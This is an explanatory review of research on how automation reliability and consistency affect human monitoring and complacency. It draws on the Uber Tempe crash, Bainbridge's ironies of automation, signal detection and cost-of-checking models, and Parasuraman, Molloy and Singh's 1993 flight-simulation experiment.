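# How the reliability and consistency of automation affect human monitoring

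## Reliable automation and the people who check it

Human monitoring of automation means watching a machine that does a task by itself and stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, control-room staff with chemical plants, drivers with cars that steer themselves, and a growing number of professionals with AI systems whose output they sign off. Since the early 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have asked how the quality of a machine affects how well people monitor it. They usually start from automation reliability, the share of cases in which the system gives the right output.

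On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The only person in the car was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the car had been driving itself for some 19 minutes when it reached the spot. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path correctly. When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the system was designed to leave the response to the operator. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip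 looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to "automation complacency" and drew a general rule from earlier research: the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss its failure. One crash cannot establish that rule. The count of fifty thousand trips doesn't measure reliability, because it leaves out how often operators had to intervene, and watching television at the wheel breaks the rules however reliable the automation is. But she was not the only operator to look at a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent video checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

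As a machine improves, the person backing it up has fewer errors to find and less reason to look. It is hard to say how much this matters. Suppose a machine is right 95 per cent of the time and its checker detects and corrects 80 per cent of its errors (her catch rate). One case in 100 then stays wrong (the residual error rate). If the machine improves to 99 per cent and the catch rate halves to 40 per cent, the residual error rate falls to 0.6 in 100, so the pair does better even though the checker has become much worse. If she stopped checking altogether, the rate would only return to one in 100. The lower catch rate is dangerous when someone still plans on the old one, or when the machine's few remaining errors are the serious ones. Uber's design had both problems, because it assumed that the operator would be attentive at the moment when its software could not cope.

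### Wiener's question and Bainbridge's ironies

The word "complacency" came into the subject from aviation accident reports, in which investigators had blamed crews for it. In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied human factors in aviation, called for experiments. These were needed because an investigator who already knows that a crew missed something can always call the crew complacent, and the label adds nothing unless someone can measure complacency separately from the accident. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experimental response in 1993.

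In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why monitoring might be a bad job to give anyone. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants. She began with the point that a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove him still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation.

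Bainbridge gave two reasons why people monitor automation badly. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for problems, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. She also argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The half-hour limit concerns rare events and would apply even to a person watching an empty radar screen without automation, whereas the second reason depends on the machine's track record. She gave no citation for the second reason, and much of the later experimental work in effect supplies the missing evidence.

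Bainbridge thought a more serious difficulty was that a plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working well. She called this "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, nobody can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear what the operator's assessment is worth.

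She was also unimpressed by the obvious remedies. Managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some proposed making signals more frequent, but she warned that operators would stop trusting the computer if its failure rate were raised on purpose. She did favour systems that fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover. Her paper is an argument and reports no experiment, so its lasting influence is not proof of its claims. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, still use "irony" in her sense, as a solution that makes its problem bigger, and extend it to training, procedures and design.

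### What counts as complacency

The most useful definition of complacency comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It has three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result, typically because they miss a failure or notice it late.

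The NTSB showed that poor monitoring by the operator contributed to the Tempe crash. Her job was to monitor, and Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She fell far below that standard. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The investigators reconstructed what an attentive driver could have seen and found that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash.

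Whether a driver counts as monitoring the automation depends largely on the standard used. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a Ford that ran into a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, killing the other driver. The Ford was steering itself and holding its speed while its driver was supposed to supervise. In the last five seconds he looked at the road ahead for about one second in total, and the investigators judged that he was over-relying on the automation. Ford's software, which tracked his eyes through a camera on the steering column, classed him as attentive over those same five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It counted only unbroken looks away of more than five seconds, so each brief glance at the road reset the timer.

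A missed failure is little proof of complacency without a stated standard for monitoring, because someone who checks a very reliable machine at a sensible rate will still be looking elsewhere when some of its failures occur. Not every author requires such a standard. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer simulation of a human monitor, uses "complacency" to mean the decline in monitoring performance that often accompanies automation. Under that definition, any drop from how well people perform without the machine counts as complacency.

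*Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green's commentary on the Tempe investigation, accepts that vigilance was bound to fade after what Green counts as 72 routine completions of the test route. But it objects to the term "automation complacency" as folk psychology that places the fault in the human's head. The objection has force against accident reports that look no further than the operator, but less against the 2010 definition, which describes a person's behavior and its consequences without attributing an attitude. Researchers have not settled on a single definition. Here complacency means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed or are noticed late, and the term implies no blame.

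### Four things that "reliable" can mean

In a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley listed "automation reliability and consistency" among the factors that affect monitoring, along with workload and how visibly the machine displays its state. Reliability and consistency are different properties, and studies often vary them together with two more. The four are:

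- average reliability over a session or a period of use;
- steadiness, meaning whether reliability stays at one level (constant) or moves between levels (variable);
- the number of failures that the person has met;
- the time, or number of cases, since the last failure.

A system's consistency is closely tied to the time since its last failure, even when average reliability is held constant. Two systems might each handle 200 cases and get 180 right. One is 90 per cent reliable throughout, while the other alternates between blocks of 50 cases at 80 per cent and blocks of 50 at 100 per cent. Both fail 20 times, but users of the variable system see whole blocks without an error, so the two systems differ in the time since the last failure as well as in consistency.

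Changing the average reliability is even harder to do cleanly, because it also changes the number and spacing of failures. If the constant system's reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent, a user who checks 200 cases meets two failures instead of 20, with an average of 100 cases between failures instead of ten. An experimenter would need to run 2,000 cases to bring the count back to 20, and participants would then be more tired and more practised. At 99.9 per cent, if failures occur independently, a person who checks 200 cases has about an 82 per cent chance of meeting no failure. Most participants would therefore give the experimenter no failure to score, and most of the others would meet only one.

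When a person misses an error by a very reliable machine, there are at least three possible explanations. The machine's high reliability may have weakened the person's monitoring. The constancy of that reliability may have weakened it, in which case people would monitor a machine more closely if it had the same average reliability but a more uneven record. Or the person may have missed the error because errors were rare, as people tend to miss rare things even when no machine is helping them. These explanations call for different remedies, but the NTSB's rule about better automation does not distinguish between them. Changing only the average reliability in an experiment would not show which one is correct.

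### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, distinguishes between a person's ability to tell signal from noise and their willingness to report a signal. For someone checking a machine, the signal is an error in the machine's output. Flagging an error is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection.

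The table gives invented counts for three people who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| Checker | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, flags readily | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 2.1 |
| Reads everything, flags only when nearly sure | 26 | 24 | 19 | 931 | 2.1 |
| Flags readily, but passes a third of the outputs unread | 27 | 23 | 63 | 887 | 1.6 |

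The last column is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It is the difference between the hit rate (here hits out of 50) and the false-alarm rate (false alarms out of 950) after each is converted into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). A d′ of zero means that the person flags correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before flagging an output, commonly computed as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. The two people who read everything distinguish correct from incorrect outputs equally well, but the one with a c of about 1.0 needs more evidence before flagging an output than the one with a c of about 0.2.

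The cautious reader catches 26 errors and the person who skips catches 27, so a study that reported only catch rates would treat them as the same case. The difference shows only in their false alarms. The cautious reader looks at everything and might do better if false alarms had less serious consequences for her, while the other has stopped looking at part of the work, which is much closer to what "complacency" normally means.

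Like a human monitor, a warning system has hits, misses and a criterion, which is the threshold of evidence at which it sounds. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 99 per cent of dangerous cases and 1 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 cases it sounds correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times, so about nine alarms in ten are false. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse, or relying on a system less than its accuracy warrants, to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

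Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the machine responds, but the machine then misses more real problems, which the human has to catch. Uber's software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency that called for hard braking, partly in case the emergency was not real. The NTSB found that, for a similar reason, Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Both choices are defensible as engineering, but they rely on drivers who have had little recent practice at intervening.

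### Errors of omission and commission

People can make two kinds of error with faulty automation. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when a doctor accepts a mistaken diagnosis from a program. The Tempe operator made an omission error. The tablet that linked her to the driving system showed no alert immediately before the crash, and she did nothing until it was too late.

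People can check wrong advice against the evidence, but a missing warning gives them nothing to compare, so only someone already watching the underlying situation will notice that it is missing. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people either incorrect advice or no advice when the automation first failed after a run of correct performance. They linked incorrect advice to "automation bias", the tendency to defer to what a machine recommends, and missing advice to complacency.

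Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias as separate problems until 2010, when a review by Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model in which attention is central to both. They also wrote that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention, a condition the NTSB's rule leaves out.

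## Theories of how much checking a reliable system receives

In 1969 a researcher described the amount of theory for predicting what people do when they work alongside an automatic system and take over if it fails as "almost nil". Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, think this is no longer fair, but they still describe the theory as muddied. Researchers have explained people's performance with automation by effort, trust, vigilance, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them), and several of these explanations can fit the same missed failure.

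Four theories make specific, conflicting predictions about how checking changes when a machine becomes more reliable or its reliability stops varying. According to one, each check takes effort that is only sometimes worthwhile. According to the others, people check less because manual tasks compete with checking, because they never revisit an early judgement, or because they have learned a habit of not responding.

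### When a check is worth its cost

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to how experimenters inferred complacency. They mostly counted the failures that people missed, but even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can prove complacency without first working out how often an optimal observer would look. In 2003 Moray called people complacent if they look less often than that observer, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look about as often. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had also treated monitoring as a sampling problem in 2002.

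Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for only 10 seconds, and the operator's other work justifies checking that gauge just once every 20 seconds. If faults arrive at random, an operator who follows this optimal schedule will miss half of them. An experimenter who counted misses would call the operator complacent, even though checking the gauge more often would make overall performance worse.

A simple rule shows how reliability enters the calculation. Let p be the probability that the machine has failed on a given case, q the chance that a check catches the failure, L the loss if nobody corrects it, and c the cost of the check, including whatever other work it displaces. Without a check the expected loss is pL. With a check the person pays c and still loses L when the check misses the failure, which makes c + p(1 − q)L. The check is therefore worth making when

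p × q × L > c.

Suppose a clerk reviews invoices that a program has read. Each check costs £1 of her time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and an error that gets through costs the firm £50. If the program is wrong 12 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.12 × 0.8 × £50 = £4.80 on average, so she should check everything. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a check saves only four pence, so she should check nothing. She will then let every error through, but by Moray's standard she isn't complacent. Checking breaks even when the program is wrong 2.5 per cent of the time.

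But if an uncorrected error costs £100,000, a check at the 0.1 per cent failure rate saves £80 on average, and she should again check everything. At that failure rate, checking pays whenever the loss is more than £1,250. Under this rule, reliability alone does not justify leaving a machine unchecked, because the decision also depends on the size of the loss. The minimum loss that justifies checking rises in proportion as failures become rarer.

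Two things complicate the rule. The clerk may be worse at recognising errors when she expects few, because she demands more evidence before reporting one, so q falls along with p. She may also "correct" invoices that were right. If she spoils one correct invoice in 200, then at the 0.1 per cent failure rate she introduces about five errors per 1,000 invoices and removes only 0.8, so checking would do harm even if her time were free.

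However, the rule undervalues checks because it treats each one in isolation and ignores what a check reveals about the machine. A clerk who never opens an invoice will not find out that a software update has raised the failure rate from 0.1 to 12 per cent. A rational person therefore has a reason to check a machine of variable reliability more than a constant one with the same average, as long as they cannot predict when its reliability will change. Someone who knows that the rate is constant learns nothing about it from another check.

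The right amount of checking also depends on whose losses are counted. An operator bears the effort and boredom of a check, while much of the loss from a missed failure may fall on someone else. She can therefore follow the rule perfectly by her own values and still check far less than her employer or the public would want. She also does not know the true benefits and risks. In a 2012 conference paper on complacency, Gemma Innes-Jones described the operator as weighing the perceived benefit of monitoring less, which is a lower workload, against the perceived risk that the automation will fail.

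Moray and Inagaki also objected that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. They thought that poor system design might be the real fault. In terms of the rule, design affects both the time and effort a check takes and the chance that it works. Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams who used new equipment to monitor patients on cardiopulmonary bypass. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in cables, label the channels, zero the sensors and assign the channels to a window on the screen so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. If a team with less time had skipped this work and watched a worse display, calling the team complacent would have missed the most useful remedy, which was to improve the design.

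### Calculating an optimum for a simulated cockpit

Moray's standard is hard to apply because it requires calculating the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated one in 2004, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They used a flight simulation, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which participants keep an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks within limits and watch four engine gauges. Automation normally corrects any malfunction that a gauge shows. When it fails, the participant has ten seconds to step in before the gauge resets, and gets no feedback about misses.

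Bagheri and Jamieson gave each task a penalty between 0 and 1. For the gauges, the penalty was the share of automation failures that the participant missed. For the other two tasks, it was the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel spent out of bounds. They estimated how each penalty falls as a person looks at the task more often, partly by having people look at one task in time with a metronome. Then they assumed one look per second and searched for the division of looks among the tasks that minimized the total penalty.

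An optimal observer would look at the gauges almost equally often at both levels of reliability they considered. The gauges would get 23.2 per cent of looks at 87.5 per cent reliability and 22.8 per cent at 56.25 per cent reliability, or about one look every 4.3 seconds in both cases. Bagheri and Jamieson explained that failures arrive unpredictably, so catching a given share of them takes the same rate of looking however many there are.

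This differs from the clerk's rule, under which a more reliable machine should get fewer checks, because the model counts the share of failures missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the automation failed to correct two at the higher reliability and seven at the lower. One miss is therefore half of the failures in the first case and a seventh in the second, so each failure of the more reliable machine counts three and a half times as much. If every failure carried the same loss, the optimal rate of looking would fall as reliability rose. Two competent analysts can therefore judge the same person differently if one assumes the job is to catch a fixed share of failures and the other assumes it is to keep the total loss down.

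Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to eye movements they had already recorded from 24 people. Those whose automation had a constant reliability of 87.5 per cent looked at the gauges less than the other groups did and less than the optimum. Over two hours of practice, their monitoring became less efficient during the first three ten-minute blocks, then improved, and was comparable to the other groups' by the eighth. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which other researchers expected to grow with long exposure to a reliable machine.

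That conclusion depends on defining complacency as something that grows. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition doesn't require growth, so by their definition participants were complacent in the early blocks and later corrected themselves. The standard is also imperfect because it assumes that people look at each task at regular intervals, and that the only drawback of looking at a normal gauge is what they might miss elsewhere. A participant who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in ten minutes, which is 70 looks per failure if there are two failures and 20 if there are seven. If fruitless looks are themselves tiring, the optimal rate of looking should be lower for the more reliable machine.

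### Manual tasks and trust

The participants with constant high reliability eventually looked at the gauges about as often as the others, but they continued to detect fewer failures. A theory based only on how often people look cannot easily explain this, because a person can look at a display without taking in what it shows.

The attention theory that Parasuraman and Manzey set out in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* allows for this, because it concerns what people attend to as well as where they look. Manual tasks compete with the automated one for limited attention. If a participant in the flight simulation neglects the joystick, the aircraft soon drifts out of the rectangle in front of her. If she neglects the gauges, usually nothing happens, because the automation deals with the malfunction. Her attention therefore shifts towards the manual tasks, and more so if she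 trusts the automation. According to the theory, when this neglect has no bad consequences, she trusts the automation more and neglects the gauges further.

The attention theory's most distinctive prediction is that the harm from high reliability should shrink or disappear when the person has nothing else to do. A rational sampler would also check more then, because checking would not take time from another task. The two theories differ over whether the person is making a mistake. Under the attention theory, people can neglect a machine that they would check more if they thought about it, and a larger stake in the outcome may not be enough to redirect their attention.

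Bagheri and Jamieson's data offer only mixed support for the idea that manual tasks draw attention away from monitoring. Participants in every group looked at the joystick task less than the optimum and at the fuel task more, so the two manual tasks did not benefit equally. The automation's reliability had no significant effect on how well people did either task. If people with more reliable automation checked it less and looked at the manual tasks more instead, they did not perform those tasks measurably better. But with about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

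The role of trust is harder to establish. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. If trust explains missed failures, people who give higher ratings should monitor less and miss more failures. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) reported a relationship of that kind.

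Such a correlation is weak evidence that trust causes the misses, because poor monitoring can also raise trust. Someone who rarely checks a machine sees few of its failures, and so has reason to rate it highly. In the flight simulation, where the gauges reset themselves and nobody tells participants what they missed, a participant who overlooked every failure might conclude that the automation was nearly perfect. The machine's reliability can also raise trust and reduce checking without either affecting the other. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to change trust without changing the failures people encounter, for example by describing the same machine differently to two groups, and then measure how often each group checks it.

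### Early judgements that people stop revisiting

In a different theory, the main problem is the machine's consistency. The psychologist Ellen Langer used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for forming a view of something on first encountering it, having no reason to question that view, and continuing to apply it after circumstances change. Routine and repetition encourage this. Applied to automation, the theory is that people decide early how good a machine is and then stop gathering evidence. They have no reason to reconsider if the machine behaves the same way in every session, but if its reliability keeps changing, they do, so they continue to watch it.

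This is the clearest theoretical basis for the claim that constant reliability, as distinct from high reliability, weakens monitoring. It implies that people will also check a steadily mediocre machine too little, because someone who has settled on the view that the automation corrects about half of all malfunctions is as committed to that view as someone who thinks it corrects nearly all of them. A rational sampler, by contrast, would check the mediocre machine often, because each check has a good chance of finding an uncorrected malfunction.

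First impressions are also especially important in this theory. Two people might encounter the same number of failures in an hour, one mostly in the first ten minutes and the other mostly in the last ten. If early commitments matter, the first person should monitor better for the rest of the session, even after a long run of correct performance. But the theory doesn't specify how long a commitment takes to form or how large a change is needed to break it, so a defender could explain a null result by saying that the change was too small for people to notice.

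Langer's account is one of the theories that attribute poor monitoring to mindlessness, and research on vigilance gives some reason to doubt them. In vigilance tasks, people watch for rare signals, which typically make up 2 to 5 per cent of events in laboratory studies. Grier (2003) wrote that researchers had traditionally regarded such tasks as tedious but undemanding, and argued that people get worse at them because they cannot keep up the effort of sustained attention. If that is right, a tired monitor may miss a failure while trying hard to find it, and breaking up her routine would help only if it also gave her a rest. However, vigilance tasks need not involve automation, so this evidence doesn't rule out that people form premature judgements about machines.

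### A network that learns not to respond

Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky thought that researchers had good evidence about when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but no strong psychological theory to explain it. They proposed one in 2000 in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A connectionist model is a computer simulation made of simple units joined by connections whose strength changes with experience. The network learns which events call for a response, without being programmed with an attitude to automation.

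When a person works manually, every malfunction requires an action, which strengthens the connection between seeing a malfunction and acting on it. Under automation, a malfunction usually goes away without any action, and each time it does, the connection weakens. If the automation stays on without a break, almost every event trains the network not to respond, so it doesn't respond when the automation fails.

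A single connection with a strength between 0 and 1 illustrates the principle. Suppose the strength moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each malfunction the person has to correct, and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each one the automation corrects. With automation that is 87.5 per cent reliable, the strength settles at an average of about 0.13. If the person then takes over for one block of 16 malfunctions, it rises to about 0.84. After another block with the automation back on, it falls to about 0.26. Manual control helps in this example, but most of the benefit is gone within about ten malfunctions of turning the automation back on.

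Farrell and Lewandowsky tried to explain both why monitoring declines under automation and why it improves when an operator intermittently takes back control, the "adaptive recovery" of their title. Reproducing these known findings shows that a learning mechanism can produce them, but not that people work this way, since a different mechanism might produce the same pattern. The mechanism is somewhat plausible on other grounds. Bagheri and Jamieson cite Jerison and Wing's 1963 proposal that detecting a signal rewards looking and so makes people look more. At the optimal rate of looking in Bagheri and Jamieson's simulation, participants with the more reliable automation get that reward less than a third as often as those with the less reliable automation.

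In the calculation above, the connection strengthens after every automation failure, including the ones the person missed. But in the flight simulation a missed failure resets itself, and to the participant it may look like one more malfunction that the automation handled. If missed failures weaken the connection too, and its strength sets the chance of detecting the next failure, the strength drifts towards zero. Telling people which failures they missed should then help considerably, even if the automation's reliability stays the same.

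The example also shows that a habit of not responding does not by itself explain why constant reliability would do harm. The connection's average strength is about 0.28 whether reliability alternates between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent or stays at 71.9 per cent. Explaining a difference requires a further assumption, such as that the person acts only when the strength exceeds 0.3. She would then rarely act with the constant machine, but she would act during the alternating machine's worse periods, when the strength climbs to nearly 0.4.

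### Is complacency a folk model?

Some critics doubt that complacency belongs in any of these theories. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed that the field pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of human performance.

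British railway investigations illustrate the problem. Aerossurance reports that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed track-worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of them, more than any other factor. In a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015, a team had walked back from its work site unharmed while trains were still running. It assumed that it could do the same after lunch. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. No automation was involved, and calling the team complacent adds little to saying that it had done the same thing before without harm. Aerossurance raises the possibility that investigators were using "complacency" as a convenient label.

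Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They cited a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and ratings, with help from computational models. They also argued that these concepts are distinct from performance and, contrary to the critics' claim, can be falsified.

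The reply defends three concepts convincingly, but complacency is not one of them, and success in measuring trust does not guarantee that complacency can be measured. Moray's objection provides a better defence of complacency, because once an experimenter has stated how often a person should look, the claim that someone looked too little can turn out to be false. Bagheri and Jamieson used their standard this way to argue against a diagnosis of complacency that the detection scores alone would have supported. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore much weaker against an experimenter who set a standard beforehand and recorded where people looked than against an accident investigator.

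A constructive answer to the first charge, about relabelling, is Innes-Jones's suggestion to replace complacency with two questions: did the person perceive the risk, and if so, did they tolerate it? Someone who thinks the machine fails once in 10,000 cases when it fails once in 100 needs better information, while someone who knows the true rate and has decided that checking isn't worth the trouble needs an easier check or a larger share of the consequences.

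### Results that would separate the theories

All four theories can explain why a busy person misses a failure by a machine whose reliability is high and constant, so demonstrating that effect again would not help to choose between them. Their predictions differ when an experimenter changes one condition at a time. The table gives the change in monitoring that follows most naturally from each theory.

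| Change | Rational sampling | Competition for attention | Premature commitment | Learned non-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reliability is low instead of high | More | More, as trust falls | Little change | More |
| Reliability varies unpredictably around the same average | More | More only if trust falls | More | Depends on further assumptions |
| The person has no other task | More | Much more | Little change | Little change |
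| A missed failure costs more, but failures are no more frequent | More | More only if priorities shift | Little change | Little change at first |
| The person works manually for a time, then the automation resumes | Little change | Little change | More, if it prompts a new judgement | More, then fading |

The most direct test of premature commitment compares monitoring of automation with constant high reliability and automation with constant low reliability. If people monitor both equally poorly, and monitor automation with variable reliability better than either, average reliability cannot explain the difference. If they monitor the constant low-reliability automation well, constancy is at most part of the explanation.

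People may check a machine more when its reliability varies, either because the changes keep them from settling into a routine or because it is rational to keep testing a machine whose reliability might change. An experimenter could separate these explanations by announcing the schedule of changes in advance. A rational person who knows that the machine will be reliable for the next ten minutes should check it less during that time, since checking would tell her nothing new about its current reliability. If the changes work by preventing routine, people should stay more alert throughout.

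Changing the stakes tests whether people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of missing a failure. An experimenter could pay participants ten times as much for each failure they catch while keeping the number and timing of failures the same. If participants then looked at the display much more often, that would suggest their earlier neglect was a choice. If they looked more but caught no more failures, the problem would be what they took in from the display, and raising the stakes further would be unlikely to fix it.

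## Laboratory experiments on steady and changing reliability

The claim that steady reliability itself weakens monitoring rests mainly on one experiment. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson later used for their model. Twenty-four people did all three of the simulation's tasks at once for four 30-minute sessions, with only the engine-gauge task automated. The other 16 only monitored the gauges.

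Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, had already described the three-task experiment and how automation failures appeared on the display. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red warning light came on and the software corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on while one pointer drifted away from the middle of its scale, so anyone who watched only the lights would have missed every failure.

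The 24 people formed four groups of six, which differed in how many of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block the automation corrected.

| Group | Reliability | Automation failures in the first 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 87.5% (14 of 16) in every block | 20 |
| Constant low | 56.25% (9 of 16) in every block | 70 |
| Variable, starting high | Alternates between 87.5% and 56.25% | 45 |
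| Variable, starting low | Alternates between 56.25% and 87.5% | 45 |

For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, so that every malfunction became a failure.

Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught 82 per cent of failures on average, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught 33 per cent. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. Taken together, the two constant groups had the same average reliability as the variable groups, 71.9 per cent, and met the same average number of failures, so neither factor can explain the gap of 49 percentage points.

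### What the 1993 experiment supports

Monitoring did not differ significantly between constant high and constant low reliability, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. If people monitored badly because the machine rarely failed, participants who saw seven failures every ten minutes should have done much better than those who saw two. The result fits premature cognitive commitment, the theory that had led the team to vary consistency. It supports the claim that constant reliability weakens monitoring, but not the claim that high reliability does, for which the experiment is often cited.

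However, the comparison between high and low constant reliability was weak because each group had only six people. If catch rates within each group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 36 points, such as 15 per cent in one group and 51 in the other. It would probably have missed a difference of 15 or 20 points, which would matter a great deal in practice.

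Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, notes that participants whose variable automation started out poor caught failures at about the same rate as those whose automation started out good. If people form a lasting opinion of a machine early, a bad first ten minutes should have left them more watchful. The comparison again had six people in each group, so it is only slight evidence against the theory.

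The evidence that constant reliability worsens monitoring is stronger than these comparisons suggest, partly because the difference persisted after the automation stopped working. All participants then faced 16 failures in each block. Those used to constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer failures than the others. The rarity of failures during this period cannot explain the remaining gap, so something must have carried over from the previous 100 minutes.

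Parasuraman and colleagues also checked several more mundane explanations. The groups had caught malfunctions equally well when they monitored by hand, before the automation took over. They also responded equally fast. People with variable reliability did the joystick and fuel tasks as well as everyone else, so their better monitoring did not measurably harm their other work. This last finding bears on Moray's objection that a person who misses failures may be dividing their attention sensibly. Participants with constant reliability could apparently have caught many more failures without neglecting the other tasks, although a modest decline in those tasks could have gone undetected in such small groups.

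The 33 per cent itself is harder to interpret. The experimenters told participants that the gauges would be automated and to focus on the other two tasks. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Someone who barely looked at the gauges was therefore still following the instruction to focus on the other tasks. Everyone was told the same thing, so the instructions don't explain the gap between the conditions, but different instructions might have produced a much higher catch rate with constant reliability.

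Even the "high" reliability in this experiment was poor by practical standards, since the automation failed on one malfunction in eight. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities between 99 and 100 per cent, which the experiment did not test. At 99 per cent, with malfunctions arriving at the same rate, the automation would have failed about once an hour.

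The effect on uncorrected malfunctions also depends on how reliable the automation is. If the 33 per cent catch rate held for the constant high group, people and automation together left about 8.4 per cent of malfunctions uncorrected. With variable reliability, the figure was about 5.1 per cent, because people caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures even though the automation was much worse. But constant automation with 95 per cent reliability would match that result even if its supervisor caught nothing. The experiment is therefore a better argument against relying on the supervisor when automation stops working altogether than for making good automation less consistent.

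### When monitoring is the only task

The 16 people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. So the pointer movements were evidently not too hard to see. The result is closer to what the attention theory predicts than to what premature commitment would most naturally imply, which is that steady automation dulls people's monitoring whatever else they are doing.

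This result doesn't prove that reliability has no effect on a person with a single task, because a small effect would not show up when everyone catches nearly everything. Failures were also frequent enough to keep someone who was only monitoring occupied. Bainbridge's warning that attention lasts about half an hour concerned displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas this gauge needed attention at least twice every ten minutes.

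An earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), recounted by Prinzel, hints at what happens when failures are fewer. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that advised them about possible collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second. The experimenters had expected them to miss failures, but this did not happen. Parasuraman's team attributed the result to the short session and the single task, so they added the joystick and fuel-tank tasks.

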